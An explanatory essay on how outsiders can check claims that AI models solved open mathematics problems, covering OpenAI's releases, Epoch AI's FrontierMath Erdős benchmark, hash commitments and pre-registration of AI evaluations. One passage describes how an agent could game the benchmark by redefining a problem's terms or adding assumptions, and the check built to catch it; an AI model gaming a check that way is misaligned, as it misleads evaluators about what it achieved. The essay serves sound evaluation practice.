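In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", as AIChief's *OpenAI Declares 80-Year Math Problem Conquered* recalls. Erdős problems are mathematical questions posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who lists more than 1,200 of them on a website, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom had marked the ten as open only because he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in papers other people had already published, and Weil deleted the post.

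Nobody disputed that the solutions were correct, and finding them was useful because Bloom had missed them. The mistake was assuming that a correct answer to a problem listed as open must be new. An announcement that an AI has solved something raises four separate questions, and good evidence on one may not help answer the others.

| Question | What an outsider needs to answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the result correct? | The result itself, and a competent referee or a proof-checking program |
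| Is it new? | A search of earlier work by people who know the field |
| Did the AI do it unaided? | The complete transcripts |
| How many attempts failed? | A list of everything the testers tried |

Mossel's demands for openness cover only the first three. Mathematics shows most clearly how much the four can differ, because correctness is unusually easy to check there.

### OpenAI's 372 results

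On September 21, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it had begun training on August 28 had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The advisory group, AGMAI, consists of nine mathematicians. It asked colleagues how a company should release such results, using a case in which OpenAI had announced many results without details, and received over 600 replies, according to its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). Until the proofs came out, outsiders couldn't answer any of the four questions about them.

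OpenAI published 722 papers on October 6. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company divided its findings into 372 groups and put the number of problems the model had faced at roughly 4,000. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reviewed what the release did and didn't contain (*On mass-produced math*, 2026).

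About 156 of the results (42%) came with complete proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean users write out every step of a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows. A proof that passes is correct, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement it proves is the problem mathematicians had in mind. Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet done this for the release.

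How much work an outsider has to do depends on the formal statement. One of the papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement is nine lines and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library. A specialist can therefore check the statement in minutes and leave the proof to Lean's kernel. Someone outside OpenAI has also rerun the kernel's check.

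The remaining 216 or so results need human readers to check them, and mistakes turned up quickly. OpenAI withdrew three papers on October 7 because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues counted another 14 that needed repairs, which they consider normal in research mathematics. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it covers only the errors found within days. The papers also depend on each other. A 62-page paper on whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two others from the same release, so an error in either could invalidate it.

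Some of the results have since become more secure. For many of OpenAI's solutions to Erdős problems, Epoch AI had listed the problem as solved and linked to the Lean proof by the end of October. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that on November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself, which supersedes the 7/8 result. Most of the 216 or so results without a complete Lean proof will not be accepted until specialists have read the papers.

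### A new theorem, a new idea and somebody else's idea

The 7/8 theorem was certainly new, because mathematicians had been trying to prove something like it for over a century. It's less clear how new the ideas are, since the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe contamination in research as a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a solution from its training data, much as GPT-5 retrieved the solutions to Bloom's ten Erdős problems from the literature. Towards the other end, it combines known techniques in a way that would earn a human a publication. They say experts may need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. A company that announces a "new result" should therefore say whether it is claiming a new theorem or a new method. An earlier paper that proves the theorem would refute the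 first claim, but experts have to judge whether a method is new.

A literature search can't find work that nobody has published. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that the same internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, by proving that the equations for fluid flow can develop a singularity in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the announcement drew questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research, and about whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. Those questions don't affect whether the proof is correct, but to answer them an outsider would need to see the model's prompts and possibly its training data.

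OpenAI's October release does little to help outsiders check its results. Only ten of them came with the prompts and what OpenAI called "reasoning traces", which Leech and colleagues found to be compressed summaries of the attempts. For the other 362, a reader can't tell whether somebody typed "solve this problem" or suggested the method that worked.

Besides asking for better records, AGMAI asked AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers can't use. If outsiders could use the model, they could see how much help it needs. But complete transcripts would resolve most doubts about human help on a particular proof, and a company can publish them without releasing the model.

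### What 4,000 problems do to the headline

OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried, which companies had rarely done before. The 372 results amount to about 9% of the 4,000 problems. According to Leech and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's account, 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed.

An earlier announcement had given a success rate of 45%, which would have meant 1,800 solutions on the new list of 4,000 problems. The earlier and new rates could both be right if the earlier problems were easier or if OpenAI had chosen them differently, but either percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how the company drew up its list. The 4,000 is also a count of problems rather than attempts, so it doesn't show how many tries each solution took.

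Cost raises the same difficulty. Leech and colleagues report that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which they very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI said that the 7/8 theorem didn't come from its standard procedure, so it probably cost much more.

### Tao's objections to the evidence

Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had raised these problems in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Adamczewski and Bloom quote him as saying that the evidence from such announcements has mostly "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions." They list four shortcomings that he identified:

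- Companies announce successes and leave out failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate.
- They often don't disclose the number of attempts or the computing cost.
- Nobody outside knows how much mathematicians guided the model.
- It's often unclear how much of the solution was already in the literature.

OpenAI's announcement of August 1, 2026 is an example of the first two. The company reported that an early internal version of Astra had solved ten problems in mathematics and computer science on which there had been no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent the same money on and failed to solve.

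Even the reported cost was ambiguous. Willison understood it as less than $2,000 per problem. But Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes an OpenAI statement that the tokens cost about $2,000 in total, which could also mean all ten problems together. The two readings differ by a factor of ten, and neither includes the cost of the failures.

### FrontierMath Erdős

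Epoch AI responded by running its own test. From the Erdős problems still open in August 2026, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he thought hardest and most interesting. Each had to be a problem whose solution, if a human produced it, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. The harness is public, and no human guides the model.

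This deals with Tao's objections fairly directly. Epoch fixed the list of problems beforehand and reported the result for every problem, so the failures are as visible as the successes. The budget is public. Because the problems were open, a model whose training data ended before August can't have memorised a published solution. Adamczewski and Bloom also wanted to compare models, which is impossible when each company picks its own problems.

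An agent could cheat by redefining a term in the problem so that the statement becomes trivial, or by adding an assumption. Epoch therefore uses a program called Comparator, which accepts a submission only if the statement is identical to Epoch's own copy and the proof uses no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard ones. Comparator also reruns the whole proof through Lean's kernel. The agent has no internet access, but it can search a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

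GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%). Two earlier OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none. With so few successes, these rates are very uncertain. Wilson's formula gives a range of about 1% to 10% for Astra, and a model that solved none could still have a success rate of up to about 5% on similar problems. If Astra and one of the other models were equally good and had two successes between them, one model would have both about half the time.

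Epoch's further attempts with Astra make luck a less likely explanation. These had larger budgets and varying setups, so Epoch doesn't count them towards the score. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the totals, including the benchmark run:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of the successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
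| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in the benchmark run and then solved them again in all eight further attempts, always for less than $300. The other four models each tried both problems once and failed. Astra was almost certainly better on at least those two problems.

The table also shows how misleading it can be to report only the cost of successes. Epoch spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, or more than $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. The cheapest successful attempts on those problems cost $1,586 in total. If Epoch had published only those attempts, it could have announced that Astra solves famous open problems for about $320 each.

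Epoch made a mistake with the budget too, and its record of the mistake is a good model for others. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when the test ran, so Epoch used those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The real prices were about twice as high, and Astra's unsuccessful attempts had cost $545 to $572. Epoch recalculated the cost of every attempt and excluded a disproof of problem 1 because it had cost $405. It also reported a flaw it couldn't correct. When the model had spent $300 at the real prices, its budget tool still showed about $140 remaining, and the model might have worked differently if the tool had shown the correct balance. A reader who disagrees with excluding problem 1 can put it back and get 4%.

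### Why 3% doesn't contradict 372

OpenAI credits its October release to the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, not to Astra. According to Axios, the company described that model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Astra's result on FrontierMath Erdős a few weeks earlier, when it solved only 2 of 68 problems, therefore doesn't show that the release was exaggerated.

The tasks also differed. Bloom picked the problems that looked hardest, whereas OpenAI's 4,000 covered most areas of mathematics. Epoch also required a Lean proof within the $300, which can take far more work than the mathematics. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, the written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that wasn't yet in the Lean library. More than half of OpenAI's 372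 results came without a complete Lean proof and would have scored zero under Epoch's rules.

The most visible difference is that 372 is a count and 3% is a rate. Dividing OpenAI's full solutions by the number of problems posed gives 6%, which isn't very far from 3%. The models and problems were different, so the closeness doesn't confirm either figure. But it does mean that a sceptic who says "AI fails on most important open problems" and an enthusiast who says "AI has solved hundreds of them" could both have been right in October.

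Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by October 29, people or AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 originally open problems, and many of the solutions were in OpenAI's release. The benchmark scores date from September 1, before GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out, so under the three-month rule they no longer count as evidence about frontier models.

Future models may have trained on the solutions, so Epoch plans to leave out any problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. None of the models it had evaluated by October 29 had a published cutoff later than June, so the full list was still usable for them. If a model's training data includes all 17 solutions, 51 problems remain. GPT-6 Astra and the other four models all scored zero on those 51, since the two problems Astra solved are among the 17. No one has solved these 51 problems,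 so a low score on them will be weaker evidence of inability than a low score on the original list.

### What a usable record contains

A complete transcript begins with the first instruction and includes the system prompt, any uploaded files, tool results and whatever the product remembered from earlier conversations. A reader can then find where the decisive idea first appears and see who wrote it. A summary isn't enough, because its writer decides whether a human's hint was important.

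Transcripts can be faked, since anyone can edit the text of a chat in a web browser before taking a screenshot. A link to a copy on the AI company's website is better evidence because the user can't rewrite the model's answers there, but the copy may leave out saved instructions and memories. If the company itself made the claim, it controls the only copy. Outsiders can still rerun any code in the transcript to see whether it gives the output shown, and repeat the prompts on the same version of the model if they have access. The best protection is for somebody outside the company to run the model, as Epoch did. Epoch has published transcripts for some of the solutions from its own runs, including the model's reasoning and the code it ran.

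The record should also include every attempt, even those that crashed or that the testers abandoned. This list is much easier to compile during the work than afterwards. When OpenAI entered First Proof, a challenge with unpublished research problems, its researchers prompted the models and didn't keep clear records, according to The Stack. No one can now establish exactly how much those prompts helped.

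The important cost figure is the total for all attempts, along with the prices the testers used to calculate it. The cost of the successful attempts is also worth giving, but only next to the total.

People may contribute more than hints. Somebody chose the problem, perhaps because they suspected that a certain method would work. Somebody may also have picked the best of 20 drafts, repaired a gap or written the paper. OpenAI stated that the model found the arguments in the August papers and that people then prepared the papers with its help. That is a perfectly good way to work, and disclosing it makes the claim more precise.

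These items suit a reported discovery. For tests in general, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. It recommends openness by default, with some exceptions. Evaluators should keep a large share of their test questions private to limit contamination. They should also withhold questions about weapons, which could help somebody build one, and full accounts of how testers got around a model's safeguards, which would show others how to do the same.

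In those cases, ISED suggests describing how the evaluators built and checked the questions, adding invented examples if it's safe, and giving the sensitive details to governments or other trusted bodies. The public then has to rely on somebody else's reading of the evidence.

### When companies keep the evidence secret

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. One of them described a new attack. The proofs were in Lean, and a panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, November 2026) that the attack doesn't break the current US standards. Anyone who doubted the panel could read the same papers.

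On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced jointly that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders have nothing to check. There are good reasons for this secrecy, since a published attack could be used before anybody had replaced the vulnerable software.

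Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). This is strong evidence that the discovery is correct and new, because an agency with its own cryptographers would be very unlikely to endorse a false alarm that affects its country's security. The false-pass rate is therefore low, and it would be lower still if we knew that the British had repeated the analysis instead of relying on the American one. Anthropic and OpenAI also moved up their own switch to newer cryptography to the first half of 2027, which suggests they believed the finding, because switching is expensive.

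None of that is evidence that the models worked alone, since the agency would have confirmed the weaknesses even if cryptographers had spent months guiding the models. Its confirmation gives no information about failed attempts either.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) is harder for outsiders to check because its conclusion is an estimate rather than a theorem. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

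Readers can learn from this that a competent outside group saw the data and reached that conclusion. They can't check whether another group would have reached a different one. This matters more here than with a mathematical proof, because experts who should agree about a correct proof may well disagree about a company's productivity data. METR showed some independence by saying that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. It could also help readers by publishing the estimate it would have made using only the evidence left unredacted. If that estimate were close to the published one, the redactions would matter much less.

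Outsiders assessing a confidential review should ask who chose the reviewers, what they saw and whether they were free to disagree in public. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, answers some of these questions for the mathematicians' group. The idea for the group came out of OpenAI's response to a critical open letter, but its members receive no pay from the company, nobody else takes part in their discussions, and they have accepted no limits on what they say in public apart from confidentiality. A week after Hairer wrote this, the group publicly asked companies to stop doing what OpenAI was doing, which is better evidence of independence than Hairer's assurances. AGMAI advises on how to release results, and its involvement doesn't mean it has checked the proofs.

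| Substitute for open evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel with full access | The claim convinced these experts | Whether other experts would agree, and whatever the panel wasn't shown |
| Confirmation by a government agency | The finding is real and serious enough to act on | How much the AI contributed and how often it failed |
| Solving a challenge that outsiders set | Somebody at the company can do it | The method, and whether an AI found it |
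| Hash now, document later | The document existed on that date and hasn't changed since | Whether anything in it is true |

A challenge can be very convincing in cryptography. Outsiders could encrypt a message with a method that a company claims to have broken, and the company would send back the contents. Everybody could verify the answer without learning how the attack works. However, the company would have to reveal which method is vulnerable, and the test works only for practical attacks. A weakness that cuts the time needed to break a code from a trillion years to a million may be an important discovery, but nobody can demonstrate it by decrypting a message.

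### Publishing a hash first

Scientists faced a version of this problem long before computers. In 1610 Galileo wanted credit for a discovery about Saturn that he wasn't ready to publish, so he sent colleagues a scrambled Latin sentence. The original sentence reported that he had seen Saturn in triple form, because he had mistaken its rings for two companions. Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters into a sentence announcing two moons of Mars. Mars does have two moons, which astronomers discovered in 1877, so Galileo's letters would have supported a claim to a discovery he never made.

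A cryptographic hash function does the same job without that flaw. It turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, for example 64 of them with the widely used function SHA-256. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file or to construct two files with the same string. To commit to a document $m$, a company picks a long random number $r$ and publishes

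$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means that one is placed in front of the other. Later it releases $r$ and $m$, and anyone can recompute $c$. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, somebody who suspected that the document was a single sentence naming a vulnerable algorithm could hash that sentence for every algorithm in use and see which one matched.

If Anthropic published a separate hash for each passage it removed from METR's assessment, and METR checked the hashes at the time, readers could later confirm that the released passages were the ones METR had seen. Anthropic could also release the passages one at a time, as each stopped being sensitive.

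Even with hashes, a company could commit to 20 contradictory predictions and reveal only the one that came true. It should therefore number its commitments, publish them in one place and promise to reveal all the predictions by a stated date. Someone outside the company should hold a copy of the documents and the random numbers in case the company later refuses to reveal them.

The December announcement complicates the use of hashes, because hash functions are themselves a kind of cryptography and the companies haven't said which algorithms are weak. A careful publisher could hash each document with two functions of different design, such as SHA-256 and SHA3-256, and post both results. Anyone who wanted to swap the document later would then have to find a replacement that matched both.

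## Committing to the test before seeing the results

Pre-registration means publishing a dated record of the hypothesis, the method and the decision rule before any results exist. In a dispute about AI, this plan for the test is the document most worth dating, and a hash can show that it existed on a certain date. Either side can still complain about the test or ask for another, but nobody can quietly change what the first one was supposed to show.

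### Why psychology and medicine adopted it

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) begins with Brian Wansink. His food laboratory at Cornell University became famous for reporting, for example, that larger plates make people overeat. Investigators later found that the lab had often sliced and reanalysed its data until something looked significant. Journals retracted 18 of its papers, and Wansink resigned.

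Trying different analyses until one gives a significant result is called p-hacking. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. One analysis of pure noise therefore has a 5% chance of looking like a discovery, but 20 independent analyses have a 64% chance of producing at least one false discovery. A researcher can p-hack without meaning to cheat, because each change, such as dropping an odd participant or choosing a different measure, can seem reasonable.

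In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published replications of 100 psychology studies. Vaccaro recounts that 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did, and their effects were about half as large as the originals. Some of the original findings may still be true, because a replication can fail by bad luck. But bad luck wouldn't produce a gap that wide if the effects were as large as first reported.

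Medicine started preregistering studies earlier because drug companies profit from positive results. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) describes how this incentive led to a culture in which researchers often hid evidence of side effects or of drugs that didn't work. Most jurisdictions now require researchers to register the methods and analysis plan of a clinical trial beforehand. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and holds more than half a million studies.

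Carro and colleagues think AI companies have the same incentive. In their reports on new models, the companies say little about why they chose the benchmarks they included, or whether they ran others and left them out.

### Why cheap tests need it more

A psychologist who wants to try another version of an experiment has to recruit and pay more people, which limits how many versions they try. Someone testing a language model can try another prompt in seconds for a few cents and leave it out of the published result. Standard benchmarks are also cheap to run, but their questions and scoring are fixed. People who write their own tests can change the questions and scoring too, at little cost.

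Suppose a model gets 70% of a certain kind of question right whatever the prompt, and an enthusiast would like to report 80%. On 50 questions, a single prompt has about an 8% chance of scoring 80% or more by luck. If the enthusiast tries 20 prompts, each on its own 50 questions, the chance that at least one gets there is

$$1 - (1 - 0.079)^{20} \approx 81\%$$

At a cent per question, the whole search costs $10. A sceptic who wanted to report 60% could do much the same.

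Vaccaro cites the economist John Horton and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that it was hard to see the benefit of pre-registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that pre-registration restrains researchers as cost used to, and points to meta-analyses, which combine the results of existing studies. These cost almost nothing to run, yet researchers widely endorse registering them because there are so many ways to choose which studies to include.

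Publishing the code doesn't solve the problem either. Anyone can then rerun the best-scoring prompt and may well get a similar score on the same questions, but they can't see from the code the 19 prompts that scored lower.

### What goes into a registration

Vaccaro's template is for behavioural experiments on AI models, such as the anchoring simulation with its 2,430 versions, but it suits capability tests just as well. These are its most important fields:

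| Field | What the researcher writes down | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, such as `gpt-4-0125-preview` instead of "GPT-4", the randomness settings and the date of access | Switching versions after a bad result |
| Prompts | The full text, including system prompt and examples | Rewording the question until the answer changes |
| Limits and retries | The maximum length and time, and how often to repeat a failed request | Giving extra attempts to the favoured side |
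| Exclusions | What to do with refusals and unreadable answers | Dropping them only when they hurt |
| Pilot history | How many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis | Presenting the best of 15 prompts as the only one |
| Decision rule | The main measure, the statistical test and the threshold | Moving the threshold to fit the score |

Exclusions can change a score more than one might expect. If a model answers 60 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 20, it scores 60% if refusals count as failures and 75% if the tester leaves them out. Either rule can be right, depending on the claim, but a tester who waits to see the answers can choose the rule that gives the score they prefer.

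The pilot history is the field that someone used to registering studies on people would be most likely to forget. Vaccaro thinks it is legitimate to try 15 prompts before settling on one. Readers still need to know about the earlier attempts, because the researcher may have chosen the final prompt for giving the expected result.

If another model will grade the answers, the registration should include that model's version and instructions. Researchers can also register a planned change, such as using harder questions if the model being tested gets over 90% right in a first stage. When they register, they declare that they haven't started collecting data. When they report the results, they label any analysis they didn't plan as exploratory, meaning that it suggests a hypothesis to test later.

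PREP-Eval, which Carro and colleagues designed particularly for small and medium-sized teams, makes registration part of a six-phase procedure. In the first phase, the evaluators state why they are running the test and what would count as success. In the second, they choose the methods and the analysis. In the third, they write a project plan and submit it to a repository that records the date. They collect the data in the fourth phase and analyse it in the fifth. In the sixth, they draw conclusions, review what went wrong and file a final report alongside the original plan, explaining every deviation from it.

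Vaccaro wants researchers to finish and disclose pilots before registering, while PREP-Eval puts pilots in the fourth phase and has evaluators document any changes that follow. Vaccaro's order seems safer for a dispute, because anyone who makes a change after a pilot has already seen results, and the other side will suspect their motive even if the change is sensible.

PREP-Eval also allows private registrations that only a review board or another trusted party can read, which makes sense for tests of dangerous abilities. But Carro and colleagues point out that public registrations have an advantage because outsiders can ask for changes to the plan. Somebody who has already secretly finished the study will find it awkward to agree to those changes.

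### What official bodies ask for

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. In February 2026 it published points its members agree on, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarised in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. One of these points is that evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test. This is much weaker than pre-registration, because evaluators who have stated their purpose can still choose the prompts, exclusions and threshold later.

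The guide that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July goes further. Its list of definitions calls pre-registration best practice for AI evaluations and describes it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before work on the model begins. The description doesn't include publishing anything, so evaluators could follow it without showing their plan to outsiders.

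The guide also recommends that evaluators divide their questions into three sets. They use the first, perhaps two to five questions, to get a feel for the model's behaviour. They use the second, typically 70–80% of the questions, to adjust prompts and settings, recording every change. They don't look at the remaining 20–30% until they have finished adjusting, and only those questions count towards the reported score. According to the guide, using the same questions to choose settings and calculate the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work.

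The percentages are a rule of thumb that suits large benchmarks better than small disputes. If a quarter of 200 questions are kept for the final test, a score of 70% on those 50 has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Two people with 200 questions would usually do better to adjust on 50 and test on 150.

In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide in January 2026 on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a second draft on November 24, which is open for comment until February 22. "SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current term for AI, and uplift is the improvement in what people can do with its help.

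NIST describes its guidelines as voluntary, and the network offers its guide as best practice, so evaluators can ignore both. Some already do more than is required. According to Carro and colleagues, AISI has said that it pre-registers its evaluations and that this speeds up the work.

### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Pre-registration works best when the data don't exist yet. A psychologist who hasn't recruited anyone can't have seen the results. But a researcher can query a language model at any time, so they can run the whole study in secret, keep the version that worked and then register it.

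To get round this, Thomas and colleagues propose that the researcher finalise the procedure on current models and register it together with a rule for which future models are eligible. Only the result on the first eligible model that a company releases afterwards counts, so nobody outside that company can have adjusted the prompts to suit that model.

To test how well this works, they used two tasks in which they knew there was nothing to discover. In one, models classified each of 100 scientific peer reviews as written by a human or an AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the right answer was presumably always "human". In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries, each covering two consecutive days of one person's meals, and picked the day with fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs. A dishonest researcher would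 want to find that AI had written many of the reviews, or that a diet seemed to work by the second day.

The researchers tested 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in 11 configurations, which varied the wording, examples, randomness settings and number of items per prompt. They counted a configuration as producing a false effect if the model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

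| Task | False effects found | Gone on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) |

A cheat who registered the most promising configuration did somewhat better, though testing on the next model still blocked at least 60% of those attempts. But when Thomas and colleagues built a true difference into the diaries, a test on the next model detected it about as often as a second test on the original model did.

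They also followed their own advice by registering the study on March 25, 2026. The first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, appeared six days later. Seven configurations had produced false effects on the model before it, and six of them failed on Grok. With only seven cases, the underlying failure rate could be anywhere from 49% to 97%.

I think the paper should have compared its two main percentages with how often all configurations succeeded. Across all the models, only 44 of 184 usable results on the diaries (24%) crossed the 53% line. A configuration picked at random would have failed on the next model about three times in four, which is roughly how often the tuned ones failed, so the successes on that task seem to have been mostly luck. On the peer reviews, 12% of all results crossed the line, but 26% of the successful configurations crossed it again on the next model, so some of those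 prompts probably had a real effect that lasted beyond one release. The protocol is good at removing luck but less effective against a bias that several models share.

New questions for the same model would also remove luck, and Thomas and colleagues didn't test which method blocks more false effects. In both methods, part of the test doesn't exist at the time of registration.

Frequent releases help here because each one is a fresh test subject, though they are usually a nuisance for testers because they put old results out of date. Somebody who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next eligible model. The eligibility rule has to be strict enough that a stranger could apply it, or the researcher can find a reason to skip an unwelcome release. Thomas and colleagues named four companies, excluded small and special-purpose models,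 and said in advance that they would discard a model if more than half its answers were unusable.

This method can't test a claim about a particular model that already exists, such as "GPT-6.2 Astra can do this", because the next model may be better or worse than Astra. Employees of the company that makes the next model may have had early access to it, so their registrations need a different safeguard.

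Committing to a test in advance suits broad claims about impossibility. Someone who says no language model can do a certain task is also predicting that the next one will fail. If they register the task and the grading today, they can't complain later that enthusiasts picked a favourable model, and enthusiasts can't explain away a failure by saying the model was old.

### Registering the rescues too

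A registration usually sets out what each side will conclude if the test runs as planned. It should also list every fault that would lead either side to reject the result, such as the company serving the wrong version of the model or a question having two right answers.

A fault belongs on the list only if somebody can check for it without knowing the score and it voids good results as well as bad ones. "The prompt was unclear" fails the first condition because people find a prompt unclear mainly when the answer is wrong. It could be replaced with "two people who haven't seen the model's answers disagree about what the question means."

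It helps if each side also writes down the false-fail and false-pass rates it expects. If either rate is high, both sides can improve the test before spending money on it.

Some faults will be unforeseen. The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to judge the explanations people then give. In "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes" (1970), he argued that scientists are right to protect a central idea by revising the assumptions around it, and that we should judge the whole series of revisions instead of any single one. He called the series progressive if the revisions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if each revision only explains away the latest failure.

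By this standard, Bryan Caplan did well. He suspected that GPT-4 owed its A to his blog post, and he tested that explanation with a new exam. If he had said that the model didn't "really" understand economics, without naming a question it would get wrong, no exam result could have counted against his claim.

A complaint that isn't on the list shouldn't change the result of the registered test. It can justify a second test, but only if the person making it registers a prediction that the other side doesn't expect to come true.

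Lakatos set no limit on how long a degenerating series may continue, because he thought it could always recover. Paul Feyerabend objected that under a standard without a time limit, nobody ever has to give up. That may not matter much in science, where people can work on rival theories for decades, but a dispute that is supposed to end needs a limit, and two revisions each seems generous.

### A complete registration

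Suppose an enthusiast and a sceptic disagree about whether Claude Fable 5.2 can arrange meetings by email. They could post the following on a site that records the date, such as OSF Registries or AsPredicted:

> We are registering this test on 14 December 2026, before its cases exist. The enthusiast claims that when five colleagues write in an email chain when they are free, Claude Fable 5.2 finds the hour that suits all five in at least 90% of cases. The sceptic expects 80% or less. On 15 December the attached program will write 200 email chains, each with exactly one suitable hour, using that day's closing value of the FTSE 100 share index as its random seed. On 16 December we will run the model once on each chain through Anthropic's API, with high effort, no system prompt, no tools and at most 20,000 tokens per answer, and save the model name that the API returns with each answer. Each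 chain will follow this prompt: "Below are emails from five colleagues. Find the one hour next week when all five are free. End with the day and the starting time." We tried four prompts on 30 other chains with this model and chose this one because it got 27 right, while the others got 21, 24 and 26. We tried no other models. If the API returns an error, we will repeat the request up to three times, and if there is still no answer, replace the case with the next one that the program writes. We will not repeat a run for any other reason. We will both read all 200 answers, accept the right time in any format, and count refusals and unfinished answers as failures. If the model gets 171 or more right, the sceptic will accept the claim in public. If it gets 170 or fewer, the enthusiast will withdraw it in public. The test is void, whatever the score, if the API returns a different model name,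 if we have to replace more than ten cases, or if more than four chains turn out to have no suitable hour or several. We will then repeat it once with new cases. No other fault changes the result. We will publish every prompt and answer by 23 December, even if the test is void.

The test uses the share index because neither person can predict or control it, so neither can try the cases in advance. The threshold of 171 is fair to both sides. A model with a true success rate of 90% has about a 2% chance of scoring 170 or fewer, and one with a rate of 80% has about a 3% chance of scoring 171 or more. If the true rate is 85%, neither person was right, and the outcome is close to a coin toss.

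The enthusiast should be a little nervous about the pilot results. The chosen prompt got exactly 90% of its 30 cases right, but it was the best of four prompts, so part of that score was probably luck.

### Does it work, and do people comply?

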